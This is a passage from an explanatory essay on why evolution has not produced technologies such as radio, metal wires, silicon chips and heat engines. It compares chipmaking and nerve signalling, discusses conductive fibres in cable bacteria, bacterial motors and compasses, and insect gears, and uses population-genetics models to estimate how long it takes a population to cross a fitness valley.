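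Hertz's equipment was no use for sending messages, but much of it came from technology that was already useful. Telegraph companies had been stringing wires between towns since the 1840s, so copper wire, batteries and trained Morse operators were easy to find. In 1890 the French physicist Édouard Branly found that a tube of loose metal filings conducts electricity much better when a spark goes off nearby, which gave radio a more sensitive detector than a spark gap.

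Guglielmo Marconi combined a spark transmitter and a tube of metal filings with tall aerials connected to the ground. The longer aerials gave off longer waves and greatly increased the range. Early sets had trouble separating one signal from another, but tuning improved around the turn of the century. Vacuum tubes gave engineers a steady, fast oscillator in the 1910s, though radio continued to rely mainly on sparks for a time afterward.

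Ships were the obvious market for Marconi's radios because telegraph wires couldn't reach them, but a ship's radio was useless if nobody on shore was listening. Marconi's company therefore built shore stations and rented radios to ships along with trained operators.

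## Metal wires and silicon chips

Radio sets ran on vacuum tubes until the 1950s, when manufacturers began to replace them with transistors. A transistor is a switch or amplifier with no moving parts, in which a voltage at one terminal controls the current between two others. A microchip can hold billions of transistors on a piece of silicon, joined by metal wires. Making a chip takes far more successive steps than smelting iron or building a spark transmitter, so chips are a good test of how much serial construction can explain.

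### From quartz to a working chip

Chipmaking starts with quartz, a crystalline form of silicon dioxide (silica) and the main ingredient of most sand. *Purer than pure* (Roussilhe, Pirson and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of purification. First, a furnace uses carbon to remove the oxygen, much as in iron smelting but far hotter, and leaves silicon that is 98–99% pure. A chemical plant then turns this silicon into a gas and deposits it as a solid with about one foreign atom in a billion. In the third stage, manufacturers melt the silicon at 1,414 °C, dip in a small seed crystal and slowly pull it out. The liquid freezes onto the seed as one continuous crystal, with at most about one foreign atom in 100 billion. Only about 35 factories worldwide can make such crystals into wafers, the thin discs on which chipmakers work.

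The chip factory builds the circuit in layers. One machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, another projects a pattern onto it, and others etch away the uncovered parts, add new material or fire ions into the silicon to change how well it conducts. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, which must line up to within nanometres, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*. A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so a cubic metre of air in the cleanest factories contains at most ten particles larger than 100 nanometres.

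Counts of the steps in making a chip vary widely. ASML, which makes the machines that project the patterns, says hundreds in one guide and thousands in another. Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues (2026) also say hundreds in *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication*, with wafers returning repeatedly to the same kinds of machine. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* gives about 5,000 for a modern factory. The sources probably differ in what they count as a step, since printing a single layer involves coating, baking, exposing, developing, cleaning and inspecting the wafer.

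The most advanced chips typically take 120 days to produce, according to figures from the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus (van Gerven, 2025, *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*). Spread over 5,000 steps, that averages about 35 minutes a step. Wafers spend part of that time waiting, because they travel in batches of 25 and some machines process them one at a time. Rapidus plans to handle every wafer individually and promises to finish in 50 days, or 15 for urgent orders.

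A chip can't compute anything until the end of manufacturing, because the factory makes the transistors first and the wiring that connects them afterwards. For weeks the wafer carries billions of unconnected transistors, though engineers can measure a few test transistors along the way. Each step also has to be almost perfect. If each of 5,000 steps ruined one chip in a thousand, fewer than 1% would survive (0.999^5000 ≈ 0.7%). If each step ruined one in ten thousand, about 61% would.

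### How an animal grows

A tadpole, by contrast, swims, feeds and flees from predators while it grows the legs of a frog. A growing animal can also recover from damage that would ruin a half-finished chip. For example, a human embryo that splits in two in its first days can become healthy twins. Repair continues in adults, whose bodies replace most cells in the lining of the gut every few days.

Cells also carry their own tools. Every growing cell contains ribosomes, which assemble proteins, including the protein parts of new ribosomes. In a rich broth, the bacterium *E. coli* can copy itself, tools included, in about 20 minutes. A chip factory can't copy itself and buys its machines from specialist firms, its wafers from crystal growers and its gases from chemical companies. Roussilhe and colleagues estimate that the industry uses more than 85% of non-radioactive elements, while the human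 body needs only about 25 elements. An organism that made chips the way people do would also have to evolve most of that supply chain.

The number of steps matters less than it may seem. A fertilised egg could produce the some 30 trillion cells of an adult human in only 45 rounds of doubling, though each round involves thousands of chemical reactions. Chipmakers similarly save steps by printing billions of transistors at once. A body could probably carry out 5,000 steps in order if the early ones gave it something useful.

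### Switches made of protein

The voltage-gated ion channels in animals' nerve cells are switches that work much like transistors. Each is a protein in the cell membrane with a pore that opens when the voltage across the membrane changes. A resting nerve cell pumps ions across its membrane, which keeps its inside about 70 millivolts more negative than its outside. If something raises the voltage by about 15 millivolts, sodium channels open. Sodium ions rush in and raise the voltage further, which opens more channels a little way along the nerve, and so the impulse spreads. Within a millisecond or two, the sodium channels close and potassium ions flow out, which restores the resting voltage.

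A voltage-gated ion channel resembles a transistor in that a small voltage controls a current. By one measure it is the better switch. At body temperature, an ordinary transistor needs at least 62 millivolts to increase its current tenfold as it turns on. The sodium channels in a squid's nerve need only about 10 millivolts, because several electric charges in the protein move together. A channel is about 10 nanometres across, smaller than a complete transistor on any current chip.

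A channel protein switches much more slowly than a transistor because it has to change shape to open. This takes around a tenth of a millisecond, while a modern transistor can switch in a few trillionths of a second.

Signals also travel more slowly along nerves than along wires. The fastest human nerves conduct at roughly 120 metres per second, so an impulse takes about 8 milliseconds to travel a metre, roughly the distance from the foot to the spinal cord. A signal in an ordinary copper cable travels 1.7 million times faster, at about two thirds of the speed of light, and covers a metre in 5 nanoseconds. The difference is smaller inside a chip, because the wires are so thin that their resistance usually slows signals to a few per cent of the speed of light or less.

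A nerve is slow because it has to keep rebuilding its signal. Body fluid conducts poorly and the membrane leaks, so a voltage change fades within a few millimetres unless ion channels further along the nerve boost it. Many vertebrate nerves have a fatty wrapping called myelin, which reduces these losses and lets the impulse jump about a millimetre at a time. Squid have no myelin and rely on thickness for speed. Their giant nerve fibres can be a millimetre wide and conduct at about 25 metres per second.

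Animals therefore benefit from faster signals, and some give up a lot of space to get them. A wire that carried signals faster than an ordinary nerve of the same thickness could improve an animal's fitness, so the lack of such wires needs another explanation.

### Bacteria that grow their own wires

One group of organisms, the cable bacteria, does have electrical wires. Biologists first described these bacteria in 2012. They live as long chains of cells in the mud of seas and lakes, where they feed on sulphide deeper in the mud but need oxygen from near the surface. Cells at the deep end take electrons from sulphide, and cells up to several centimetres away pass those electrons to oxygen, according to *Comparative genomic analysis of nickel homeostasis in cable bacteria* (2024). *Efficient long-range conduction in cable bacteria through nickel protein wires* (2021) reports that the current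 runs along a chain of more than 10,000 cells.

The current flows through fibres in the cells' outer envelope. In *Pullulan Coating Preserves High Conductivity in Cable Bacteria Wires*, Gerzhik, Pankratov and colleagues (2026) count about 60 fibres in one large species, each about 50 nanometres thick. *The organo-metal-like nature of long-range conduction in cable bacteria* reports a median conductivity of 27 siemens per centimetre and a range of 2 to 564. The table also includes figures for chains of iron-containing proteins, which some other bacteria use to move electrons, from *Model Structures and Electron Transfer Properties of Conductive Nickel-Organic Nanoribbons* (Russell, Zwijnenburg and colleagues, 2026).

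| Material | Conductivity (S/cm) | How many times better copper conducts |
|---|---|---|
| Body fluid | 0.01 | 60 million |
| Chains of iron-containing proteins | under 0.05 | over 12 million |
| Cable bacteria fibres, median | 27 | 22,000 |
| Cable bacteria fibres, highest measured | 564 | 1,100 |
| Copper | 596,000 | 1 |

*Cable bacteria* compares the current measured in the fibres, relative to their thickness, with that in the copper wiring of household appliances. Copper would carry the same current with a voltage at least a thousand times lower.

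The bacteria have little need for copper, however. At the median conductivity, 60 fibres one centimetre long have a combined resistance of about 31 million ohms. A current of one nanoampere, roughly the scale on which these bacteria work, would lose about 0.03 volts along them. That is a small loss compared with the nearly one volt supplied by the reaction between sulphide and oxygen.

Researchers have only recently worked out what conducts the current. The 2021 paper found that each fibre has a conducting core inside an insulating shell of protein, and that the fibres conducted less well when the researchers removed nickel from the core. *A hierarchical nickel organic framework confers high conductivity over long distances*, a 2025 preprint by some of the same researchers, found a bundle of intertwined ribbons in each core. The ribbons are stacks of flat molecules in which carbon and sulphur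 link the nickel atoms.

Chemists call this kind of structure a metal-organic framework and have spent years designing such materials to store gas and speed up reactions. Nobody had previously seen an organism make one, according to The Debrief's *Scientists Discover Bacteria Growing Microscopic “Electrical Wires” With Extraordinary Conductivity*. It gives the width of a ribbon as about 1.4 nanometres and its estimated conductivity as 150 to 15,000 siemens per centimetre. Even the highest figure would be only a fortieth of copper's conductivity. The researchers calculated the range from the current through whole fibres and the much smaller area of the ribbons, and have not yet measured a ribbon on its own.

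In most biological materials, electrons hop from one molecule to the next, and each molecule has to adjust its shape slightly around the new charge. If neighbouring molecules interact strongly enough to outweigh the energy needed for this adjustment, a charge can spread over several of them and move more easily. Russell and colleagues simulated different ways of stacking the nickel molecules, and several of the more stable stacks met this condition. That could explain the high conductivity, but nobody yet knows how the ribbons stack or how many nickel atoms each molecule contains. Justesen, Madsen and colleagues (2025) also found that conductivity varies between fibres by three orders of magnitude, which any explanation has to account for.

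These bacteria weaken the case for fundamental inability. The nickel in their fibres is not metallic, so they never had to turn metal ions into a continuous piece of metal. They evolved another way to achieve much the same effect, a possibility that Bostrom and Sandberg warn against overlooking.

### Why such fibres never became nerves

Oxygen may be one reason animals don't have such wires. Gerzhik and colleagues report that the fibres lose their conductivity within hours in air but keep it for months in nitrogen or a vacuum. Most animals need oxygen, which could damage the fibres, though tissue contains much less of it than air does and a living cell could replace damaged fibres. Fibres coated with pullulan, a carbohydrate from a yeast-like fungus, conducted for about ten times as long, so evolution had already produced a suitable coating in another organism.

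Animals also had no chance to inherit the fibres. The cable bacteria lineage may have split off about 560 million years ago, according to The Debrief. By then, animals had probably evolved nerves or were close to doing so. Bacteria occasionally pass genes to animals, but an animal would probably need to acquire many genes at once to make a working fibre. Biologists don't yet know how the bacteria make the nickel framework.

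Even if an early animal had acquired the fibres, they would have made disappointing nerves. Changing the voltage along a wire means charging up its insulation, and a thin wire with high resistance does this slowly. The time for a signal to get through is roughly:

t ≈ CL² / (σa)

Here L is the wire's length, a its radius, σ its conductivity and C the capacitance of each square metre of insulation, meaning the charge it stores per volt. Nobody has measured C for the fibres, but 0.01 farads per square metre, the usual value for a cell membrane, is a reasonable guess.

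| Signal path | Time for 1 cm | Time for 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Cable bacteria fibre, median | 15 ms | 1,500 ms |
| Cable bacteria fibre, highest measured | 0.7 ms | 70 ms |
| Slow nerve, 1 m/s | 10 ms | 100 ms |
| Fastest human nerve, 120 m/s | 0.08 ms | 0.8 ms |

A typical fibre would be slower than even a slow nerve over both one centimetre and ten. The best fibres would be much faster than a slow nerve over one centimetre but only slightly faster over ten, because a signal takes a hundred times longer to travel through a plain wire that is ten times longer. A nerve doesn't have this problem because its channels restore the impulse along the way.

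A thicker wire would carry signals faster. A solid cable of the best fibre material, 10 micrometres wide, would carry a signal 10 centimetres in about 0.35 milliseconds, several times faster than a myelinated nerve of the same width. But an animal would first have had to evolve a much thicker wire than any cable bacterium has. Even a thin wire might have saved a tiny animal a few milliseconds, so it is not certain that the intermediate stages would have lowered fitness.

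An animal would also have needed a way to get signals in and out of the fibres, because nerves work by moving ions and the fibres carry electrons. Cable bacteria load electrons at one end and unload them at the other through chemical reactions that supply the bacteria with energy. An animal would need one set of proteins to send electrons down the fibre when a nerve cell fired, and another to open an ion channel when the electrons arrived. Neither set would be much use for signalling without the other, which is the same difficulty Le Page saw in radio.

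### Could evolution have made a chip?

Bostrom and Sandberg think that evolution was unlikely to produce high-performance silicon chips to assist the brain, even if they would have helped. The chemistry of making silicon supports this view. Turning silica into silicon in neutral water takes an electron donor at about −1.3 volts. As with aluminium, a donor that strong would break up the water first.

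Silicon chips need fine patterning, which evolution has produced in diatoms. These single-celled algae build glassy shells of silica with regular rows of pores, some only tens of nanometres wide, and they do it at the temperature of the sea. Their shells can't compute because silica is an insulator.

But evolution can produce other semiconductors, materials that conduct better than insulators and worse than metals. The armour of the scaly-foot snail contains pyrite, an iron sulphide that some early radio makers used to detect signals. Engineers can also print transistors from carbon-based plastics at temperatures not far above body temperature. Gerzhik and colleagues report that the fibres of cable bacteria conduct about as well as silicon with other elements added to make it more conductive. These fibres act only as wires, however, because a control voltage doesn't change their current as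 it does a transistor's, according to Russell and colleagues. The materials available to evolution therefore rule out silicon chips, but not every kind of electronic switch.

The order of construction is a good reason why no organism could have evolved a modern processor in one leap. It doesn't explain why none has a single crude transistor, because people didn't begin with 5,000 steps, and shorter processes also made products that people wanted to buy. In 1947, researchers at Bell Labs in New Jersey made the first transistor from a piece of germanium, some gold foil and a plastic wedge. It could amplify a signal, and within about six years companies were selling hearing aids with transistors in them. The first integrated circuit, in 1958, contained one transistor and a few other parts. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors.

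An animal would have gained much less from a crude transistor than hearing-aid makers did. They were replacing vacuum tubes, which were bulky and drained batteries quickly. In an animal, the transistor would have had to compete with ion channels, which are tiny, sensitive and already connected to everything else. Its one great advantage would have been speed, but a single faster switch would barely shorten an animal's reactions. A person takes about 200 milliseconds to react to a flash of light. A junction between nerve cells causes a delay of about a millisecond, so replacing one with an instantaneous switch would shorten the reaction by about 0.5%.

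Fast switches become valuable when many of them pass signals directly to one another, without waiting for a nerve at each stage. The first few would therefore have brought an animal little benefit, yet it would still have had to grow them and convert ions to electrons and back. This looks more like a fitness valley than the fundamental inability that Bostrom and Sandberg had in mind.

Animals that need precise timing have often managed with slow parts. A barn owl can locate a mouse in the dark from a difference of about ten microseconds between a sound's arrival at each ear, although each nerve impulse in its brain lasts many times longer. Some electric fish respond to timing differences of less than a microsecond by combining signals from many sensors.

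## Magnets, gears and rotary motors found in living things after all

In 1970, a list of human inventions missing from nature could have included the rotary motor, the compass needle, the screw joint and the working gear. Biologists have since found all four in living things. People could have argued that these would not evolve because a half-finished motor or gear seems useless, much like half a radio.

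| Structure | Found | Size | Movement | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor of the *E. coli* flagellum | 1973–74 | 45 nanometres wide | About 100 turns a second | Swimming |
| Magnetic crystals in bacteria | 1975 | 30–100 nanometres each | Cells swim tens of micrometres a second | Finding water with little oxygen |
| Screw joint in a weevil's hip | 2011 | About half a millimetre | Turns up to about 130 degrees | Moving and steadying the leg |
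| Gears of young planthoppers | 2013 | 0.4 millimetres long | Legs straighten in 2 milliseconds | Keeping the legs in step during a jump |

### A motor that turns a propeller

Many bacteria swim with flagella, long thin filaments that stick out of the cell. A flexible hook joins each filament to a motor in the cell's outer layers (Kaplan, *The connection between Darwin's finches and bacterial flagellar motors*).

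The filament of a bacterial flagellum rotates, though biologists long thought it wagged like a tail. In 1973 Howard Berg and Robert Anderson argued that it must rotate, and a year later Michael Silverman and Melvin Simon tested the idea by using antibodies to stick flagella to glass. The filaments could no longer turn, so the motors spun the cells instead.

Protons flowing into the cell drive the motor, much as falling water drives a mill. *E. coli* swims around 25 micrometres, more than ten times its own length, each second. Some marine bacteria turn their flagella more than 1,000 times a second.

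A propeller is especially useful at a bacterium's size. Friction with the water outweighs momentum so heavily that a bacterium coasts less than the width of an atom after its motor stops. A stiff paddle would produce no net movement, because the return stroke would undo the forward one, but a rotating corkscrew keeps pushing in the same direction.

Small size also makes a rotating part easier to supply. In the 1996 article on wheels, which *Creationism and the Wheel* (BioBeing, 2003) reproduces, Dawkins argued that blood vessels leading to a freely turning wheel would tie themselves in knots. A bacterium doesn't need blood vessels because diffusion is fast over short distances. A small molecule diffuses one micrometre through water in about a millisecond but takes more than a day to diffuse one centimetre, since the time grows as the square of the distance. The filament itself needs no food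 because it consists of lifeless protein. The cell sends this protein up the hollow core and adds it at the tip.

Blood supply is probably not the only reason that large animals lack wheels, since a rotating part doesn't have to be living tissue. Many clams have a loose rod in the stomach, which tiny beating hairs turn to wind in strings of mucus and food. The rod can be centimetres long, but it isn't living tissue, so it needs no blood. The nearest thing to a wheel among animals is a beetle rolling a ball of dung, according to *Scarab beetles at the interface of wheel invention in nature and culture?* (Scholtz, 2008).

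How the flagellar motor evolved is less certain. *Evolution in (Brownian) space* (Matzke, 2003) proposes that it evolved in stages that were each useful. In this account, a pore that exported proteins gained a filament that helped the cell stick to surfaces. The filament began to turn only later, and even crude, undirected movement could have helped cells to spread.

Supporters of such models often point to the injectisome, a needle-like structure that some bacteria use to inject proteins into other cells. It shares many parts with the base of the flagellum but doesn't rotate. *More obsolete Dawkinsian evidence for evolution* points out that today's injectisomes seem to be younger than flagella, so they can't be the flagellum's ancestor. They still show that a large part of the flagellum can be useful without the propeller.

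ATP synthase, the enzyme behind Muller's idea of thermosynthesis, has a rotating shaft and provides better evidence that a partial motor can work. Freethought Blogs' *eppur si muove* (2008) describes an experiment in which researchers shortened the shaft until it no longer reached its bearing. The enzyme still rotated, though haltingly, and did so more reliably with longer shafts. The researchers ran the enzyme in reverse, splitting ATP to turn it, so the result doesn't establish that an enzyme with a shortened shaft could have made ATP.

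Archaea, single-celled organisms that look like bacteria but form a separate branch of life, also swim with rotating filaments. Their motors run on ATP and evolved from a different structure than bacterial motors did, so rotary swimming evolved at least twice.

### Bacteria with a compass

Richard Blakemore was a graduate student looking for another kind of bacterium in marsh mud when he noticed cells that all swam north. According to Strange Horizons, he shone light from different sides, covered the microscope with a box and moved it to another room, but the cells kept going north. When he brought a magnet close, hundreds turned at once. He published the discovery in 1975. An Italian doctor, Salvatore Bellini, had described similar bacteria in 1963, but hardly anyone read his reports.

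An electron microscope showed two chains of five to ten dark particles in each of Blakemore's cells. The particles were crystals of magnetite, the magnetic iron oxide that also caps chitons' teeth. They are between 30 and 100 nanometres wide, which is close to ideal for a magnetic crystal. Thermal motion would keep changing the direction of magnetisation in much smaller crystals, while much larger ones would divide into regions whose magnetic fields partly cancel out.

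The chains align the whole cell with the Earth's magnetic field, like a compass needle. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards to the north, so a cell that swims north along it heads for deeper water or mud, where there is less oxygen. These bacteria do best with little or no oxygen. In 1981 Blakemore and the physicist Richard Frankel found similar bacteria in Tasmania and New Zealand that swam south, as expected.

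It might seem that a compass would need many crystals to be any use, but one is enough to make a difference. A cube of magnetite 50 nanometres wide has a magnetic moment m of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ ampere square metres. In a typical field B of 50 microteslas, the energy that holds it in line is mB, or 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. That is about three quarters of kT, the thermal energy that knocks it out of line. For n crystals in a chain, the average share of the cell's speed that goes in the direction of the field is:

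coth(x) − 1/x, where x = nmB/kT

| Crystals | Share of speed along the field |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 24% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 87% |
| 20 | 93% |

The first few crystals bring most of the benefit, and Blakemore's cells had 10 to 20 each, about the point where more would add little. This calculation assumes that the crystals can't turn freely inside the cell. Some researchers also suspect that the crystals first stored iron or neutralised harmful forms of oxygen, in which case a loose crystal would have been useful too.

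Most magnetic bacteria may have acquired the genes for their compass, a set of magnetic crystals, from other bacteria. These genes sit close together, and the McGill Bioengineering Hyperbook describes the transfer of such clusters between bacteria as a major route in their evolution.

### A screw and a pair of gears

In 2011 Thomas van de Kamp and colleagues scanned the legs of a New Guinea weevil, a beetle about four millimetres long, with X-rays and found that its hip was a screw joint. The first segment of the leg has a thread on the inside, like a nut, and the next segment ends in a matching screw. The joint lets the leg swing widely and may help hold it steady while the weevil rests or feeds.

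Some plants also have a kind of screw. A reader's comment on Why Evolution Is True's *The weevil with screws in its legs* (2011) mentions the seeds of filaree, a small wildflower. Each seed has a corkscrew-shaped tail that winds and unwinds as moisture changes, drilling the seed into the soil.

Two years after the discovery of the weevil's screw, Malcolm Burrows and Gregory Sutton reported working gears in young planthoppers of the genus *Issus*. These insects jump by straightening both hind legs at once and take off at almost four metres a second. If one leg pushed before the other, the insect would spin. The push lasts only two milliseconds and a single nerve impulse lasts about one, so it would be hard for nerves alone to move the legs in sync.

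Each hind leg has a curved strip of 10 to 12 teeth near the hip, and the two strips mesh. High-speed video showed that the legs started to move within about 30 microseconds of each other. When the researchers pulled the jumping muscle's tendon on one side of a dead insect, the gears made the other leg move too.

Adult planthoppers lose the gears at their final moult but jump even faster than the young. Their legs press against each other, and friction seems to keep them synchronised. Since this works without teeth, and a slightly rough surface might grip better than a smooth one, gears could have evolved from small bumps. Burrows and Sutton suggest that adults lack gear teeth because a broken tooth could jam the gears, and an adult can't replace it by moulting.

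Nobody has traced the history of the weevil's screw, but it probably had useful early versions too, since a hip with a shallow, slanting groove would still work. Neither joint turns all the way round, so muscles, nerves and body fluid can pass through it without getting twisted.

### Vermeij's forbidden forms

These discoveries raise the question of how many other supposed gaps in evolution are real. In *Forbidden phenotypes and the limits of evolution*, Vermeij (2015) looked for gaps among eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals, plants and fungi. Vermeij imagined organisms that would make functional sense, then checked whether they had evolved in each major group and in water, on land and in the air.

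Vermeij found 32 "forbidden" forms, which have never evolved or have evolved only in very limited circumstances. No bird or turtle bears live young, for example, although many other animals do. No mollusc keeps its body warm as mammals do. Lakes and rivers have no rigid reefs like those in the sea, and no plankton floats in the air and lives on sunlight.

Vermeij thinks most of these gaps exist because organisms have limited time and energy. Leaf-eating animals need a large gut or heavy jaws, which makes strong flight difficult. If an animal with a slow metabolism called out, it might attract a predator it couldn't escape.

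Vermeij lists at least 35 kinds of structure or way of life that did not exist 450 million years ago but evolved later, including leaves, roots, silk and flight. An observer at that time might have thought them impossible. Vermeij's paper concludes that no constraint on form is absolute, and wheeled transport is the only gap it finds across the whole tree of life.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Leaves and flight evolved later, which shows that evolution eventually fills some gaps, but it might still be unable to produce a metal skeleton. Vermeij also mostly leaves out limits due to materials and size, which matter a great deal for metals and heat engines.

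The choice of examples also affects the result. Most of the forbidden forms combine a group of organisms with a trait that other organisms already have, such as birds with live birth, so it isn't surprising that few of the traits are missing from all living things. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* warns that people always rely on the world they know when they imagine possible life forms.

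Biologists also disagree about what causes the gaps. Vermeij attributes limits on how embryos develop to natural selection, which removes bodies that don't work. Galis (2018), in *Development and evolutionary constraints in animals*, focuses on how development itself restricts the forms available. For example, nearly all mammals, even giraffes, have seven neck vertebrae, apparently because mutations that change the number tend to cause other defects.

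Vermeij's exceptions are a good reason to be careful about claiming that something has never evolved. Only one known freshwater animal, a worm from southeast Asia, bores into hard material such as shells. One species of freshwater hermit crab lives in a pool in Vanuatu. Without these two species, both ways of life would look impossible in fresh water.

At least one of the 32 gaps may have closed since 2015. Vermeij wrote that only humans were known to combine signals into messages that mean more than the sum of their parts. In 2025, Mélissa Berthet and colleagues reported that wild bonobos combine calls so that one call modifies the meaning of another.

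### How far to trust an absence

Biologists know far less about microbes than about animals. They have formally named somewhat more than 20,000 species of bacteria and archaea, but estimates of the total range from about a million (Stilianos Louca and colleagues, 2019) to as many as a trillion (Kenneth Locey and Jay Lennon, 2016).

If researchers tested 20,000 species chosen at random and found no radio in any of them, they could be 95% confident, by a standard rule of statistics, that fewer than 3 in 20,000 species (0.015%) have radio. Up to 150 species could still have it if there are a million species in total, or 150 million if there are a trillion.

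Nobody has tested most named species for radio, and named species are far from a random sample of life. Microbiologists mainly name species that they can grow in the laboratory, and many microbes, including magnetic bacteria, are hard to grow. Vermeij notes that archaea remain badly undersampled.

Even common organisms can escape notice. Strange Horizons reports that crystals from dead magnetic bacteria are the main source of natural magnetism in South Atlantic sediments up to 50 million years old. The bacteria were abundant, but few people had a reason to hold a magnet near a microscope. Biologists also overlooked cable bacteria, which are centimetres long, until 2012.

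How easily people could have missed an evolved technology depends on what it would look like. They would almost certainly have noticed an animal with a steel skeleton, but could more easily have missed a microbe with a thin, continuous film of copper or silver. A dark patch under an electron microscope could be metal or mineral, and telling which requires further tests.

For heat engines, physics gives more confidence than any survey could, because the limits on keeping part of a cell hot also apply to undiscovered species. But an organism living by thermosynthesis would be easy to miss. It would get its energy as its whole body warmed and cooled with the water, and microbiologists usually grow cultures at a steady temperature, which would deprive it of that energy. If it could also live on ordinary food, it would grow normally in those cultures and its thermosynthesis would go unnoticed.

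People have used sensitive radio receivers all over the world for about a century, so they would probably have noticed interference from any land animal that transmitted strongly. Seawater could hide a marine animal's signals. An animal that only received radio would be even harder to find, because it would emit no signal. Finding one would take experiments like those on captive robins, which researchers have tried on very few other species.

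## What the cases have in common and where they differ

If the gaps are real, no single reason explains all of them. In the table below, a decisive reason would probably have been enough by itself to keep a technology from evolving, while a contributing reason only made its evolution harder. Metals have three rows because a cell could make copper far more easily than iron and could not make titanium at all.

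| Technology | High temperature | Serial construction | No payoff from a partial version | No payoff even when complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanium skeleton | Decisive | Not a factor | Contributes | Contributes |
| Iron or steel skeleton | Contributes | Not a factor | Decisive | Contributes |
| Copper wire in the body | Not a factor | Not a factor | Decisive | Not a factor |
| Heat engine | Contributes | Not a factor | Contributes | Decisive |
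| Radio link | Not a factor | Not a factor | Decisive | Contributes |
| Silicon chip | Decisive | Contributes | Decisive | Not a factor |

No cell, working in water, could extract titanium or silicon from its minerals, so both need a furnace. Iron is borderline, while copper and radio don't need high temperatures. Heat makes an engine harder to evolve but doesn't rule it out, as the bombardier beetle shows.

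Serial construction is not the deciding factor in any of the cases. It matters most for chips, but the first transistor took far fewer steps than a modern processor. A metal skeleton or copper wire could grow gradually, as bone does, if cells could make the metal. A radio link needs fewer parts than an eye, and the bombardier beetle has already evolved a chamber and valve like those of an engine.

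In every case, evolution failed to produce the technology partly because a partial version would have brought little or no benefit. A cell gains nothing by joining its copper crystals into a short wire, and a skeleton that is only part metal would be weak at the joins. An organism with only a radio receiver would have little to receive, and one with only a transmitter would have nobody to pick up its signals. A single fast switch would barely speed up an animal's reactions, and early heat engines would have been worse than the muscle they replaced.

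The heat engine is the only case where the complete version's lack of benefit looks decisive. Muscle does the same work more efficiently and without the high temperatures. This is less certain for a very large animal with plenty of fuel, where the main obstacle may be that early versions would work poorly. A finished radio or alloy skeleton would work, but a chirp takes less energy than a radio signal, and bone can mend itself. Copper wires and chips would probably have helped some animals that need fast signals.

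### How long a fitness valley takes to cross

Three billion years might seem long enough to get past a few useless steps. Population genetics offers a way to check.

In a population of a billion (N = 10⁹), a mutation that occurs in one birth in a billion (μ = 10⁻⁹) appears about once a generation. If it raises fitness by 1% (s = 0.01), each new copy has roughly a 1% chance of escaping early extinction. The earlier rule of thumb gave 2%, but the difference doesn't matter here. So a copy that goes on to spread appears after about 100 generations.

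If the benefit requires two mutations and the first alone lowers fitness by 1% (δ = 0.01), selection removes carriers of the first about as fast as mutation produces them, leaving around Nμ/δ, or 100, alive at any time. One of those 100 acquires the second mutation about every ten million generations. Since 99 out of 100 double mutants die out by chance, the expected wait for one that doesn't is about a billion generations.

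Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, derive the general formulas:

| Mutations needed before any benefit | Rate per generation | Wait if the earlier steps cost 1% | Wait if the earlier steps are neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nμs | 100 generations | – |
| 2 | Nμ²s/δ | 10⁹ generations | 300,000–400,000 generations |
| 3 | Nμ³s/δ² | 10¹⁶ generations | about 20 million generations |

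The rates in the second column are for harmful steps. Each additional harmful step multiplies the wait by δ/μ, which is ten million. For an animal that breeds once a year, 10¹⁶ generations would take about 700,000 times the age of the universe.

If each of the three mutations were helpful by itself, the population could accumulate them one at a time. Each would take about 4,000 generations to spread, so all three would take about 12,000. Even a thousand helpful steps in a row would take only about four million generations, far fewer than crossing a single two-mutation gap with a harmful step in the middle. A complicated organ such as an eye can therefore evolve much more easily than a simple device with a single useless stage.

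The model behind these formulas assumes that the organisms reproduce asexually, that the population stays the same size and that the mutations occur in one fixed order and never reverse. Its predictions for two and three mutations agreed well with computer simulations by Weissman and colleagues, who averaged 500 runs for each setting. If equally harmful mutations can occur in any order, the rate doubles for two mutations and rises sixfold for three, which makes little difference to a wait of 10¹⁶ generations.

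Population size makes a much larger difference, because the rate rises in proportion to it. A species with 100,000 members would take ten trillion generations to produce the two-mutation change. The ocean bacterium *Prochlorococcus* numbers about 10²⁷ cells. If they formed one well-mixed population, which they don't, the triple mutant would appear thousands of times every generation. Microbes can therefore cross valleys that would stop any large animal. But only a large organism could keep a boiler hot or carry a useful radio aerial, and large animals have small populations.

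Neutral intermediates shorten the wait because a lineage that carries a harmless mutation can grow large by luck, which gives the next mutation many chances to occur. But the steps have to be very nearly harmless. In the two-mutation example, a reduction in fitness of more than about six in a million slows the process. Growing and carrying a useless aerial would almost certainly reduce an animal's fitness by more than that.

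Sex can speed up the crossing of a fitness valley or effectively prevent it. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, find that occasional mixing of genes can shorten the wait by up to several orders of magnitude, because it brings together mutations that arose in different individuals. Frequent mixing separates them again, since an animal with both mutations usually has to mate with one that has neither. The natural logarithm of the waiting time is then roughly Nδ²/s. For a population of a billion animals (N), a 0.1% disadvantage from either mutation alone (δ) and a 1% advantage from both together (s), this comes to 100,000, so the number of generations would have tens of thousands of digits. Genes on different chromosomes mix this freely in every sexual species.

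*Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (Bitbol and Schwab, 2014) shows that splitting an asexual population into isolated groups can greatly speed the crossing of a fitness valley, but only if the groups are small enough for a harmful mutation to take over one of them by chance. By the 2009 formulas, dividing the billion individuals into a million isolated groups of 1,000 would cut the wait for two mutations from a billion generations to roughly 15 million. *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* models how differences between individuals with the same genes can also help a population cross a valley.

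A population may also evolve an easier improvement instead. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* finds that populations of intermediate size are the least likely to cross a fitness valley when an immediately helpful mutation is available. Animals usually had such alternatives, because muscles, ears and eyes could all improve in small steps.

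Nobody knows how many mutations a fish would need to evolve a radio transmitter, so the formulas can't predict how long that would take. They do make the lack of intermediate benefits a strong explanation for why this hasn't happened, since even two or three harmful steps in a row can take up all the available time.

### Building outside the body

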